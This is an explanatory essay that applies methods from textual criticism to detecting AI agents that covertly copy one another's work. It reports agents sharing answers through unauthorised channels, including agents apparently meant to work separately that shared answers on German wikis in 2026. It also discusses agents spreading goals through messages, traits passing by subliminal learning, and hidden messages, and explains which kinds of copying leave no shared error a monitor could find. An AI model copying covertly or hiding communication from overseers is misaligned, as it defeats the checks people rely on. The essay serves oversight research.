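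Combining different kinds of evidence makes it possible to detect groups that are smaller or leave a weaker signal. In the same model, using four independent kinds of equal strength halves the signal each one needs. In *Using Response Times in Answer Similarity Analysis*, Gorney and Wollack (2025) found that comparing how long exam candidates spent on each question, as well as their answers, made several types of simulated collusion much easier to detect. An investigator could likewise compare how long agents spent on each subtask, if control runs show how much those times normally agree.

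The method of forming groups can introduce errors. Peng (2024), in *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection*, applied the generalised binomial test to data from a real licensing exam and merged two groups whenever a single pair of candidates, one from each group, passed the threshold. In the three sets of test centres, the largest group contained 83 to 91 percent of the candidates whom the exam provider had flagged for misconduct, but also 37 to 41 percent of the others. Some of the others may have cheated without the provider noticing, but under this merging rule one false match can also add a whole group of innocent candidates.

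Peng's version of the test also recorded answers only as right or wrong, so two candidates who chose different wrong options counted as matching. If an investigator scored agents' answers the same way, an invented count of 61,742 households would match any other wrong count.

A group of agents can also agree unusually often without being the group that shares information. Iannucci and colleagues found that their search methods returned groups with significantly more joint activity than chance would produce, even when those groups did not correspond to the known influence operation. Finding such a group of agents therefore only identifies pairs to examine for rare shared variants.

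## Reconstructing who copied from whom

Tests for excess agreement can identify a group of agents whose outputs depend on one another, but not the route the information took. If A, B and C share three rare errors, B and C may each have copied A, or B may have copied A and C copied B. Textual critics have worked on this problem for nearly two centuries, and their methods produce a tree of related copies of a text, but finding the direction of copying requires other evidence.

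### Families that fit together

Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, treats the witnesses that share a variant at a locus as a possible family. A family gets more weight the more loci it appears at. Jurczak illustrates the method with six witnesses and ten loci. The counts below are invented but lead to the same tree as Jurczak's example.

| Witnesses that share a variant | Number of loci | Families it conflicts with |
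|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | BC |
| D, E | 3 | CD |
| A, B, C | 2 | CD |
| B, C | 1 | AB, CD |
| C, D | 1 | ABC, DE, BC |

Two families conflict if some witnesses belong to both, some only to the first, some only to the second and some to neither. AB and BC conflict because B belongs to both, A only to AB, C only to BC, and D, E and F to neither, so no tree can have both families as branches. AB and ABC are compatible because ABC contains AB, and AB and DE are compatible because they share no members.

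The method then selects the heaviest set of families in which no two conflict. Here that set is AB, ABC and DE, with a total weight of 8. Replacing AB with BC would reduce the weight to 6, and no set that includes CD weighs more than 4. The three selected families determine this tree, in which each "o" is a branching point:

```
   A                 F               D
    \                |              /
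     o-------o-------o-------------o
    /        |                      \
   B         C                       E
```

A theorem that the computer scientist Peter Buneman published in 1971 guarantees that this step works. If no two families in a set cross, exactly one tree has those families as its branches. Conversely, the branches of a tree never cross. An investigator therefore needs to compare families only two at a time to tell whether they fit a tree.

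Finding the heaviest set can be computationally hard, and the difficulty grows mainly with the number of witnesses, not variants. Still, Jurczak's program found it in seconds for a tradition of 54 manuscripts with 1,425 candidate families. To see which families depend on only a few loci, the program repeats the calculation, typically 200 times, each time on a new random sample of loci in which some appear more than once and others not at all. A family's stability is the share of these repetitions in which it appears.

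Comparing families in pairs is not enough if some witnesses are incomplete. Any two of three families can be compatible wherever the text survives, even though no single tree can contain all three. The smallest such cases involve five witnesses. Jurczak's program checks for and excludes these combinations. They could also occur among agents if some finished only part of the task or if their logs broke off early.

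The method gives every locus the same weight, so a common misspelling matters as much as an invented household count. It also returns a tree for any data, so it would group agents that never had contact into families based on chance agreements. An investigator should therefore establish that copying occurred before building a tree, and then use only variants with low base rates.

### Counting differences and counting changes

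Some methods that textual critics borrowed from biology use only the number of places where each pair of witnesses differs. One of these distance methods, UPGMA, joins the two most similar witnesses, treats them as one, and repeats until all the witnesses are in one tree. Teemu Roos explains in Roelli's handbook that UPGMA assumes all lines of descent change at the same rate.

Agents could easily violate this assumption. Suppose A and B both copied a draft containing five errors that C lacks. A and C then made one further error each, but B made twenty. A differs from C at 7 loci and from B at 21, so UPGMA would pair A with C. Neighbour joining, another distance method, corrects for this by accounting for each witness's average distance from the others.

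Parsimony methods examine each locus separately and search for the tree that explains the variants with the fewest changes. In the six-witness tree, the eight loci that support AB, ABC or DE need one change each. The BC locus needs two, because the variant must have either arisen twice or arisen once and then disappeared from A. The CD locus also needs two, so the tree needs 12 changes in total. A tree with BC in place of AB would need 14.

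Parsimony and Jurczak's method choose the same tree here, but they treat incomplete families differently. If one member of a large family corrected an error that all the others kept, Jurczak's method no longer counts that locus as support for the family, while parsimony only adds one change to the tree. This matters for agents because they may adopt only part of what they read. If three agents each independently adopt half of the variants in A's file, only one variant in eight will appear in all three. Parsimony may therefore be the better choice for agents.

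### Tests on a text with a known history

Scholars rarely know the true history of a medieval text, so they have created artificial histories to test their methods. For the Heinrichi data set, volunteers copied a Finnish text by hand under controlled conditions, and the organisers recorded who had copied from what. The data set contains 37 witnesses and 1,208 loci.

The score measures how well a reconstructed tree preserves the true order of nearness, with 100 for a perfect match. In outline, the scorer takes a witness and two others, checks which of the two is nearer to it in the true tree, and then checks whether the same one is nearer in the reconstruction. Guesswork would get many of these comparisons right, so a score of 68 is less impressive than it may sound. Jurczak ran the main methods on the same data, with these results:

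| Method | Score on Heinrichi |
|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | 67.9 |
| A method that gives more weight to likely indicative errors | 68.6 |
| Parsimony | 81.7 |
| Jurczak's method | 79.1 to 82.3 |
| RHM, which compares texts by how well they compress together | 77.8 to 83.1 |
| Semstem, a statistical method designed for texts | 81.1 to 83.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a language model | 82.0 to 84.2 |

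Jurczak's method gives a range of results because twelve trees tied for the greatest weight. The heaviest set of families may therefore not be the true one, even when a computer has proved that no heavier set exists. Jurczak's method and parsimony also made largely the same errors, so agreement between them would add little confidence.

Jurczak replaced the manuscripts' names with anonymous labels and gave the table of variants to fifteen language models, including Fable 5.2. In three further runs, Fable 5.2 scored between 77.3 and 84.3. The other models that returned a tree scored well below the exact method. Jurczak could not rule out that a model recognised the text, which is publicly available.

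The models were much less reliable when they gave reasons. Eight of them cited 306 specific pieces of evidence for the families they proposed, such as a variant that certain witnesses supposedly shared. All the named witnesses shared the variant in 63 percent of cases, and only some of them did in 30 percent. To support a family, a variant must also be absent from every other witness, and only 41 percent of the citations met both conditions.

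The models that built better trees did not always cite better evidence. Only 5 of Fable 5.2's 34 citations met that standard, compared with 28 of 31 for Grok 4.7, whose trees averaged only 57.7. Anyone who asks a language model which agents copied from one another should check every variant it cites against the agents' outputs, because even a correct tree does little to support an accusation if the evidence for it is false.

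### Why the tree has no direction

The six-witness tree has nine lines, and the copying could have started on any of them. If A, B and C have one variant at a locus and D, E and F have another, the difference places the two groups on opposite sides of the tree, but it does not show which group has the earlier wording.

Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk who worked on the Latin Bible, separated these two questions in the 1920s. As Giovanni Palumbo explains in Roelli's handbook, Quentin compared manuscripts three at a time. If A sometimes agrees with B against C and sometimes with C against B, but B and C never agree against A, then A lies between the other two. This gives the chain B–A–C, which fits at least six histories. A may have been copied from B and C from A, or A from C and B from A. B and C may both have copied A, or A may have combined readings from both of them. In the other two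 histories, A and one of the others descend from a lost manuscript, and the third is a copy of A. If three agents' outputs showed the same pattern, an investigator could not tell whether A was the original source, a go-between or a copier of both the others.

To establish the direction of copying, textual critics have to decide which variant is the innovation. In a ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious, two passages appear in only three manuscripts. If the author, Thegan, wrote them, a copyist in the other branch left them out, and the three manuscripts need not be closely related. If somebody added them later, the three form a family. The modern editor, Ernst Tremp, judged the passages authentic, and the position of the root in the manuscripts' family tree depends on that judgement.

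The *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short Old French poem in seven manuscripts, shows how little even excellent data can help in choosing a tree's starting point. Jurczak found that the variants firmly establish the undirected tree, with a stability of at least 0.98 for every family. Quentin and Joseph Bédier had classified the manuscripts differently, but they proposed essentially the same tree with different starting points. Counting shared departures from Bédier's printed text favors a starting point next to manuscripts A and B, with 276 departures against 258 and 255 for the other two. But Bédier had printed the text of manuscript A, so this result is circular. If the majority reading is the standard instead, the three starting points tie.

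Agents usually leave better evidence of who copied from whom than scribes did. If the count of 61,742 households first appears in A's log at 14:05 and in B's at 14:20, A cannot have taken it from B. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013), which applies a logic-based system to stemmatology, likewise recommends using what scholars know about when and where a manuscript originated.

If agents A and B report the same wrong figure, the relevant time is when each first recorded it, not when each submitted its table. A may have submitted first but taken the figure from an early draft of B's table. Clocks on different machines may also differ by more than the time between the two records. Even if reliable times show that A had the figure first, B may not have copied it from A, since both may have received it from a third agent. A log that shows how the figure arose is stronger evidence.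 If A's log contains the faulty calculation that produced the figure and B's contains only the result, the figure probably originated with A.

Control runs can help identify the innovations. If the user supplies a reference text, Jurczak's method counts only shared departures from that text and can produce a tree with a direction. For agents, the reference could be the most common output of isolated control runs. This would avoid the circularity in the *Lai de l'Ombre*, but the investigator would still need the logs to find out which agent had a shared innovation first.

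*Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* points out another problem with trees from biology. Most of them place every surviving witness at the tip of a branch, but one surviving manuscript can be the ancestor of another. Jurczak's undirected trees also show a surviving source as a neighbour of its copies. Agents' drafts and files often survive, so the source may well be one of the outputs being compared. Two neighbouring tips could then be an agent and its copier, even though the diagram seems to show that both drew on a lost source.

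### Bédier's objection

In 1928 Bédier collected 110 stemmata from editions of French texts, and 105 of them split into exactly two branches at the top. He found this incredible, and thought editors had unconsciously kept simplifying their stemmata until they were free to choose between readings. An editor with three main branches generally has to accept a reading that two of them share, but an editor with only two can choose whenever they disagree.

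According to Paolo Trovato's chapter in Roelli's handbook, classical scholars mostly continued to use shared errors despite this objection, while many editors of medieval French sided with Bédier, who recommended choosing one good manuscript and correcting only its obvious mistakes. Bédier accepted that shared errors can identify the lower branches of a stemma, but he doubted their use at the top, where obvious errors are scarcer and scholars more often disagree about which reading is original.

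Jurczak tested the top divisions in a German series of Latin texts published between 1877 and 1919. Fourteen of the texts had enough recorded variants and an editor who stated a top division. A branch counted as supported if it was a family with a stability of at least 0.90, and as contradicted if a stable family with at least five loci crossed it.

| Result | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| The variants support the editor's top division | 4 |
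| The variants contradict it | 4 |
| The variants do not decide | 6 |

One of the contradicted divisions is in the works of Ennodius, an early sixth-century bishop. The editor separated manuscript B from all the others, but B shares 211 departures from the printed text with two of them. All four supported divisions separate a single manuscript from the rest, so in each case only one branch needed support.

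The editors did much better than chance because they had identified the lower families correctly. Random divisions into branches of the same sizes were usually contradicted. Among divisions that kept every stable family together, however, the editor's choice was no better supported than the alternatives. The fourteen texts therefore support both Bédier's doubts about the top of the stemma and his confidence in the lower branches.

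Two-branched tops can also arise without any bias. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, cite modern estimates that 70 to 83 percent of stemmata split in two, well below Bédier's 95.5 percent. They simulated many manuscript populations in which copies were made and lost at random. If a text originally had many branches but most died out, the surviving copies often descend from only two. Jurczak reports that a version of this model fitted to Old French romances produces two-branched tops in 65 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent in editors' stemmata. Loss may therefore explain most of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

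Tree-building may contribute to the rest. The heaviest compatible set includes every family that conflicts with none of the others, even if only one locus supports it. If three scribes copied the same manuscript and two of them independently made the same error, the method will give those two an extra shared ancestor that never existed.

The same mistake could lead an investigator to suspect the wrong agents. Suppose three agents each copy from one shared draft and have no other contact. Each of 200 loci has one tempting error, which each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of making. There is then a 76 percent chance that at least one error appears in exactly two of the three outputs, which would look like a private link between those two agents. Jurczak's remedy is to accept a family only if it has more support than chance agreements would produce. Control runs can provide that threshold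 for agents.

### Witnesses with more than one source

All these trees rest on the assumption that each witness had one source. Contamination, which many scholars now prefer to call mixture, violates that assumption. Paul Maas wrote in 1937 that no remedy had "yet" been discovered, and he removed the "yet" from the last edition of his book twenty years later. Contamination is also common. Tuomas Heikkilä, in Roelli's handbook, cites an estimate that 19 percent of the known manuscripts of Dante's *Divine Comedy* are contaminated, and he thinks the true figure is probably higher.

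Contamination can make a copy look like the ancestor of its own source. In an example Heikkilä takes from the classicist Martin West, the scribe of manuscript F used manuscript B but also took readings from another manuscript, now lost. F therefore has the original wording in some places where B has an error. A critic who knows only the surviving manuscripts may conclude that F is independent of B, or even that B descends from F. Similarly, an agent could copy another agent's unemployment table and correct some of the figures from the government's website, which would make its table look like the earlier version.

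Contamination is easiest to detect when a scribe used one source for the first part of a text and another for the rest. In a fifteenth-century manuscript of the life of St Symeon of Trier, the handwriting changes partway through. Heikkilä drew one tree for the text before the change and another for the text after it, and the manuscript's position differed between the two. *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated into the Language of the Stemma?* (2022) describes a related technique from biology, phylogenetic placement, which finds the best position for a new witness in an existing tree. If different parts of the witness belong in different positions, the scribe probably switched sources.

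A statistical test from molecular biology can locate such a change more exactly by finding the point where the pattern of differences between two witnesses shifts most sharply. For two manuscripts of the *Dyūtaparvan*, a Sanskrit text, the test put the most likely change of source at character 3,735. An investigator could apply the same test to the output an agent produced over several hours. A sudden shift towards another agent's variants might mark when the first agent gained access to the other's files.

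Scribes who used several sources throughout are much harder to detect. Manuscript A of the *Getica*, a sixth-century history of the Goths by Jordanes, is probably an example. The historian Theodor Mommsen, who edited the text in 1882, sorted its manuscripts into three groups and placed A in the first, as a descendant of manuscript P or of a close relative of P. A also agreed with the third group in places, which Mommsen attributed to a scribe who liked to make corrections.

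If Mommsen was right, A should share most of its departures from the printed text with the first group. Jurczak counted the substantive ones and found a different pattern:

| Groups that share the departure with A | Number of departures |
|---|---|
| First group only | 22 |
| Second group only | 22 |
| Third group only | 34 |
| Second and third groups | 37 |

No position in a tree fits all of these. The heaviest tree places A with the third group, at a stability of 0.90, and does not show its connection with the first. A later editor, Antonino Grillone, who knew a manuscript that Mommsen had not seen, gave A its own branch and marked it as contaminated. Jurczak read that edition only after completing the analysis, so it is a fairly independent check.

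Removing a manuscript from the analysis can show whether it causes a conflict. In seven copies of a prologue to the passion of St Lawrence, manuscript R paired with B in 42 percent of the resampled trees and with P in 45 percent. The conflict disappeared when Jurczak left out either R or P, which is consistent with someone having corrected R against a second manuscript. For the passion of St Donatus, leaving out up to three of the 54 manuscripts did not resolve the conflicts at the top of the stemma, so no single contaminated copy could explain them.

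### From trees to networks

Biologists have a similar problem because microbes can transfer genes between species. Part of an organism's genome then has a different ancestry from the rest, just as part of a contaminated manuscript does. Biologists represent this with networks, in which separate lines of descent can meet again. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* similarly describes a stemma as a graph with one original and no loops, in which a manuscript can have several parents.

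Some network programs, such as NeighborNet, only display the conflict. In the six-witness example, they could draw both AB and BC by replacing a single line with a box, but the box would not show whether the conflict came from copying or from chance. PhyloDAG, a program that Roos helped to develop, estimates which witnesses had two parents. It works reliably only with up to about 20 or 30 witnesses. It also assumes that a scribe working from two parents chose between them separately for each character, although scribes often copied long passages from one source.

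Heikkilä concludes that network methods have "not led to a breakthrough" in dealing with scribes who mixed sources throughout. He and Roos compared about twenty computer methods on three artificial texts. Every method did best on the text with no contamination and worst on Heinrichi, the most contaminated. Four Heinrichi witnesses had more than one source. Two of the most successful programs placed all four reasonably close to their true relatives, but a tree cannot show a second source.

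Networks of agents would differ from networks of manuscripts because agents can exchange information in both directions and read many others at once. If B reads A's file at two o'clock and A reads B's at three, a diagram of the agents contains a loop. An investigator can avoid the loop by treating every saved version of a file as a separate witness, because a version can depend only on earlier ones. Agents that start separately also have no single original, so the diagram needs several starting points.

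### When the permitted routes are known

Textual critics use variants to reconstruct an unknown history of copying, and variants that cross the main lines of descent make this harder. For AI agents, such variants could be the ones to look for, because the people in charge often already know which agents were allowed to read which files. Shared variants that these permissions don't explain are possible evidence of covert copying.

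Suppose the six witnesses in Jurczak's example are agents. A is supposed to pass its draft to B, B passes its own to C, D passes one to E, and F works alone. The same ten loci now have a different significance:

| Agents that share a variant | Number of loci | Permitted explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | A introduced it and C did not keep it |
| D, E | 3 | D introduced it and passed it to E |
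| A, B, C | 2 | A introduced it and it passed through B to C |
| B, C | 1 | B introduced it and passed it to C |
| C, D | 1 | None |

The tree-building method rejected both the BC and the CD locus because they conflicted with heavier families. Once the permitted routes are known, the BC locus is unremarkable and only the CD locus needs investigating. One locus in ten was too few to change the tree, but that one match can still have a likelihood ratio of about 500 if the variant is as rare as the count of 61,742 households.

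A variant has a permitted explanation if one agent could have introduced it and every other agent that has it could then have received it through permitted routes, in the right order. The diagram of permitted routes should also include common sources, such as prompts and web pages. If a variant has no permitted explanation, the remaining possibilities are coincidence, a common source missing from the diagram, and an unauthorised channel.

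Biologists look for transferred genes in a similar way. They use many genes to work out how species are related, then look for individual genes that do not fit. Someone investigating AI agents has the advantage of not having to infer the main tree from the same kind of data. Bédier's doubts about the top of the stemma also matter less, because nobody needs to reconstruct an original text. There are also fewer comparisons to make. Six agents form 15 pairs, but permitted routes connect four of those pairs, which leaves 11 to test.

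The result then depends heavily on the accuracy of the diagram. If an engineer had given C access to D's files and nobody had recorded it, the CD variant would wrongly look like covert copying. Very open permissions can instead hide unauthorised copying. If all six agents may read and write in one shared folder, every pair has a permitted route, so a shared variant cannot show that two agents used an unauthorised route.

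## Copying that leaves no shared error

Even with a complete diagram of permitted routes, an investigator can detect copying only if it leaves something to compare. Inferring copying from shared errors assumes that errors tend to survive it. If B copies from A but ends up with none of A's errors, their outputs may look as if the agents never had contact.

### Scribes who corrected, and scribes who made few mistakes

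Bordalejo and Robinson discuss a line of Chaucer's *Knight's Tale* in which six manuscripts have the meaningless *sertres* for *sterres*, "stars". The mistake probably comes from a misplaced abbreviation in the lost manuscript from which all surviving copies descend. Three other manuscripts and William Caxton's second printed edition have the right word, which any reader could guess from the context. Several people could have made the correction independently, so it is weak evidence that the copies sharing it are closely related.

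Careful copying can also leave too few variants to show how manuscripts are related. Robinson sorted 40 of the 46 manuscripts of *Svipdagsmál*, a pair of Old Norse poems, into five groups by their distinctive variants. The other six had at most one or two of the variants typical of any group, few enough to be coincidences. They had few variants of any kind, because their scribes and the scribes before them had copied carefully. The six might all descend from one lost copy or represent six separate lines, and their text isn't enough to determine which.

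Even a long text may not contain enough shared variants to show whether a lost copy existed. Some editors of Dante's *Divine Comedy* believe that nearly all its manuscripts descend from a single lost copy made after the common ancestor of the whole tradition. Robinson searched a digital edition for variants that this copy could have introduced, which had to appear in four particular witnesses but not in the two manuscripts of the rival branch or in two modern editions. Only 31 of 110,382 variants met these criteria, and some of those are probably coincidences. Bordalejo and Robinson concluded that the lost copy may or may not have existed.

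### How much a clean result proves

If A's output contains n independent, distinctive variants and B has none of them, the likelihood ratio is (1 − c)ⁿ, where c is again the chance that a copying agent adopts a given variant.

| Distinctive variants in A's output | c | Likelihood ratio if B has none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

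If A had no distinctive variants, a clean result is no evidence that B did not copy. With ten variants and c = 0.5, a clean result is strong evidence that B did not copy. If c is instead 0.05, an investigator who started at even odds should still put the chance that B copied at 37 percent. An investigator who reports a clean result therefore needs to say how many distinctive variants A had and how likely a copying agent was to keep them.

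### Correct answers, borrowed ideas and rewritten text

The simplest way to copy without sharing an error is to copy something correct. If B copies an accurate table of unemployment rates from A, the result looks the same as if B had compiled the table itself.

An agent can also copy an idea and express it in its own words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by language models. In 12 of the documents, the proposed method matched earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed the overlap. The documents that matched most closely had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that produced them. One system's check searched for similar papers and asked a language model to compare them with the proposal, but it rejected only about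 1 percent of proposals.

The experts compared methods, as an investigator would have to if B had borrowed A's approach. However, agents with the same task and training will often choose the same method independently. The models in this study may also have learned the methods from their training data or found them in papers they retrieved, so the overlaps are not evidence of contact between agents.

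Rewriting removes shared wording but may leave the content recognisable. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which six teams searched a collection of 100,000 articles for the sources of 200 artificial papers. Language models had written each paper by merging two to four real articles. The best system placed 85 percent of the sources among its first ten results and 96 percent among its first hundred. It did best when it searched with one sentence at a time instead of longer passages.

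The organisers had made the task easier than a real investigation by favouring papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources, and the teams knew that every paper had sources in the collection. Two agents with the same assignment would probably write similar sentences even without copying, so a search like this could at most suggest which pairs to examine.

Shared numbers may be better evidence of copying than shared sentences. Greiner-Petter and colleagues observe that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase. If B rewrote A's whole report, the invented count of 61,742 households might be the only distinctive detail left.

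### What paraphrases preserve

Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025), in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, tested whether several altered copies can reveal what the original was like. They had a language model write 100 short news items, then altered them in one of three ways: a program deleted a random sentence, six other models paraphrased the text, or the same six rewrote it, three with a positive slant and three with a negative one.

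Aguilar-Canto and colleagues used another model to convert every version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They took the median of the altered versions' vectors and measured its cosine similarity to the original's vector. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Alteration | Similarity of the median to the original | Similarity of the closest single model's versions |
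|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 0.999 | – |
| Paraphrase | 0.961 | 0.954 (Llama 3) |
| Slanted rewriting | 0.980 | 0.981 (Phi-4 mini) |

The median was usually a better guide to the original than any one model's versions, although it did not differ statistically significantly from the two models in the table. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues compare relying on the model that changes least to Bédier's preference for one good manuscript.

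These results concern the original's approximate meaning, not its wording. An investigator could not determine from a vector whether the original gave the number of households as 61,742 or 61,724. A similarity of 0.96 also does not indicate copying unless the investigator knows how similar two independent reports on the same subject would be. The experiment covered only one step of copying.

For the master's thesis *Computational Stemmatology*, Zammit (2024) built artificial families of 20 texts, using a language model to paraphrase between 10 and 50 percent of the sentences at each step. Reconstructions of the family tree generally improved as the share of paraphrased sentences rose. Zammit attributes this to the model often changing only a few words, which made texts with few paraphrased sentences hard to tell apart. Methods that compared the meanings of words almost never identified the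 original text, though the text they chose was usually only a few steps away.

Paraphrasing can therefore create evidence as well as destroy it. If B rewrites A's report, A's phrasing may disappear, but B's phrasing can show that C later copied from B. The link between A and B would still be hard to detect if B changed nearly everything. But the model in Zammit's experiment made light changes and left at least half the sentences unchanged.

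### Agents that check before they copy

A capable agent might check another agent's figure and discard it if it is wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that checking often has less effect than one would expect. They gave twelve fairly small, freely available models three separate tasks: solving a problem, judging a proposed answer, and solving the problem after a user or tool had proposed that answer. In logic puzzles, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them.

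When checks do have an effect, they remove only some errors. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A model can reject 138 by working out only the last digit, but this check would miss 137. In the arithmetic problems, two Gemma models and one Qwen model showed the clearest signs of using this shortcut. An agent with a calculator could catch both errors, but it might have to search a survey's documentation to discover that the household count was invented. Errors that take more work to check are therefore more likely to remain.

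A wrong answer can also influence an agent that does not repeat it. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised its success rate from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. If A's mistake helped B in this way, B's output would depend on A's but contain only the correct answer.

### The errors an agent adopts most readily

Kawada and Kellis also found that models are more easily persuaded by errors they were already likely to make. They ran each arithmetic problem 48 times without a hint to find the model's most frequent wrong answer. They then proposed either that answer or another wrong answer, matched for distance from the truth and whether the last digit was correct. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical error 65.4 percent of the time and the matched errors 6.4 percent of the time. All nine models in this part of the study showed the same preference,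 though often less strongly. Two large Llama models adopted their own typical errors about 99 percent of the time, but they also adopted the matched errors about 65 percent of the time.

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with an equation for the odds of the proposed wrong answer against the correct one. In simplified form it is:

```
log(odds after the proposal) = w × log(odds before) + b
```

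Here b is how much the proposal boosts the wrong answer, and w is the weight the model gives to its earlier inclination. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would have a w of 1. The nine models had w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted their earlier inclinations but did not ignore them.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the proposal multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 20. If the wrong answer was already as likely as the right one, its odds become 20 to 1, and the model chooses it about 95 percent of the time. If its earlier odds were 1 to 1,000, they become 0.63 to 1, and the model chooses it about 39 percent of the time.

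This complicates the likelihood ratio calculation, which has so far treated the base rate p and the adoption rate c as unrelated. B is more likely to copy errors that it often makes unaided, so errors with a high p also tend to have a high c. The errors that spread most easily may therefore be the least informative. The next table combines the adoption rates for Gemma-4-31B with invented base rates.

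| Error in A's output | Base rate for B | Chance that B has it after seeing it | Likelihood ratio if B has it | Chance that B has none of ten such errors after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of B's model | 0.3 | 65.4% | 2.2 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Unusual for B's model | 0.001 | 6.4% | 64 | 52% |

A shared unusual error is still much better evidence, but an investigator is much less likely to find one. If A made ten such errors and B saw them all, B would probably end up with none. An investigator who assumed that c was 0.5 for every error would take that result as almost conclusive evidence that B had not copied.

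These figures come from problems that a model could try to solve itself. An agent has no strong expectation about how many households took part in a survey, so it may accept an invented count much more readily than an unusual answer to a sum. All nine models also adopted wrong answers more often when the answers came from a tool rather than a user, and "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is". To estimate c for a particular variant, an investigator would have to show that variant to fresh copies of B in the form B could have encountered.

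### Traits passed on in training

One model can also influence another through data in which a human reader would find no sign of the influence. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
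2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The student is asked for its favourite animal, and sometimes it says "cat" much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues' proposed explanation depends on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights in a direction that also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced much of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers.

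Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the models need not have the same starting weights, training data, size or design. In the number experiments, however, the effect was usually much weaker between different models. These are the results for small Pythia models:

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, among those students |
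|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not essential. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. In their most striking case, a student model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers with its training prompt, which called it ChatGPT, but in only 0.9 percent when the prompt called it Qwen.

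It is also unclear what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling or paraphrasing the training data destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred just as often, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. The data may not have to come from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some students acquired a trait from the scores that a judging model gave their answers, although many of the settings tested showed no established effect.

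Subliminal learning requires training, so B will not normally acquire A's preferences this way by reading a list of A's numbers during a task. If B's model had trained on A's outputs beforehand, any resulting resemblance would predate the task. Control runs with B's exact weights would include that resemblance in the base rate, but runs with an earlier version of the model might not show it, which would make contact seem more likely than it was.

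During a task, agents influence each other through what they read. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas and goals that spread when one agent persuades another to adopt them through ordinary messages. Agents also wrote the ideas into files, which preserved them after the agents' contexts were cleared. These messages and files can show how an idea spread even if the agents' final outputs share no errors. The distinction between this kind of influence and subliminal learning may not be perfectly sharp, since *Mind Viruses* also mentions a study that uses subliminal learning to let one agent shift the dispositions of others it interacts with, without either side noticing.

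Agents could also deliberately hide messages in text that looks ordinary, and those messages need not produce any shared errors.

### Do more capable agents leave less evidence?

As agents improve, they should make fewer errors and correct more of the errors they read. Suppose an older agent makes ten rare errors and a copying agent adopts each with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one error appears in both outputs is 99.9 percent. If a better agent makes only one such error and the copying agent adopts it with probability 0.1, the chance is only 10 percent. A test that relies on errors could become almost useless even if agents copy just as often.

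One reply is that capable agents must still make arbitrary choices. If A's output also contains four choices that other runs rarely make, and B copies from A and keeps each choice with probability 0.3, B has a 76 percent chance of sharing at least one of them.

The textual critics John Manly and Edith Rickert tried something similar with the manuscripts of the *Canterbury Tales*. They counted agreements in readings that might be correct as well as agreements in error, and looked for groups of manuscripts that agreed persistently and consistently. This allowed them to use more of the text, but Bordalejo and Robinson point out that such agreements can mislead. A manuscript now in Oxford often agrees with two famous early copies, Hengwrt and Ellesmere, and Manly and Rickert placed it differently in different tales. Bordalejo and Robinson think the three often agree simply because they preserve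 the wording of the common ancestor.

Treating a model's usual choice as a sign of contact between agents would be a mistake. Even an unusual choice, such as a file name, may disappear when agent B rewrites agent A's work, but a choice that affects the result is harder to remove. Suppose A excludes everyone over 83 from a survey analysis, for no reason given in the task. If B copies A's result and writes its own code to reproduce it, that code has to use the same age limit, however well B checks the arithmetic. If B copies only the final percentage, the age limit will not appear in B's output, but the percentage may be distinctive if no other reasonable limit produces it.

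## A real test: the wiki on which AI agents shared answers in 2026

To judge whether an agent copied an unusual choice, an investigator needs to know what the agent could have read before making it. The edit histories of a few small German wikis provide that information for more than a thousand agent names. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work separately used these wikis to share answers to timed questions.

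### Timed questions and shared answers

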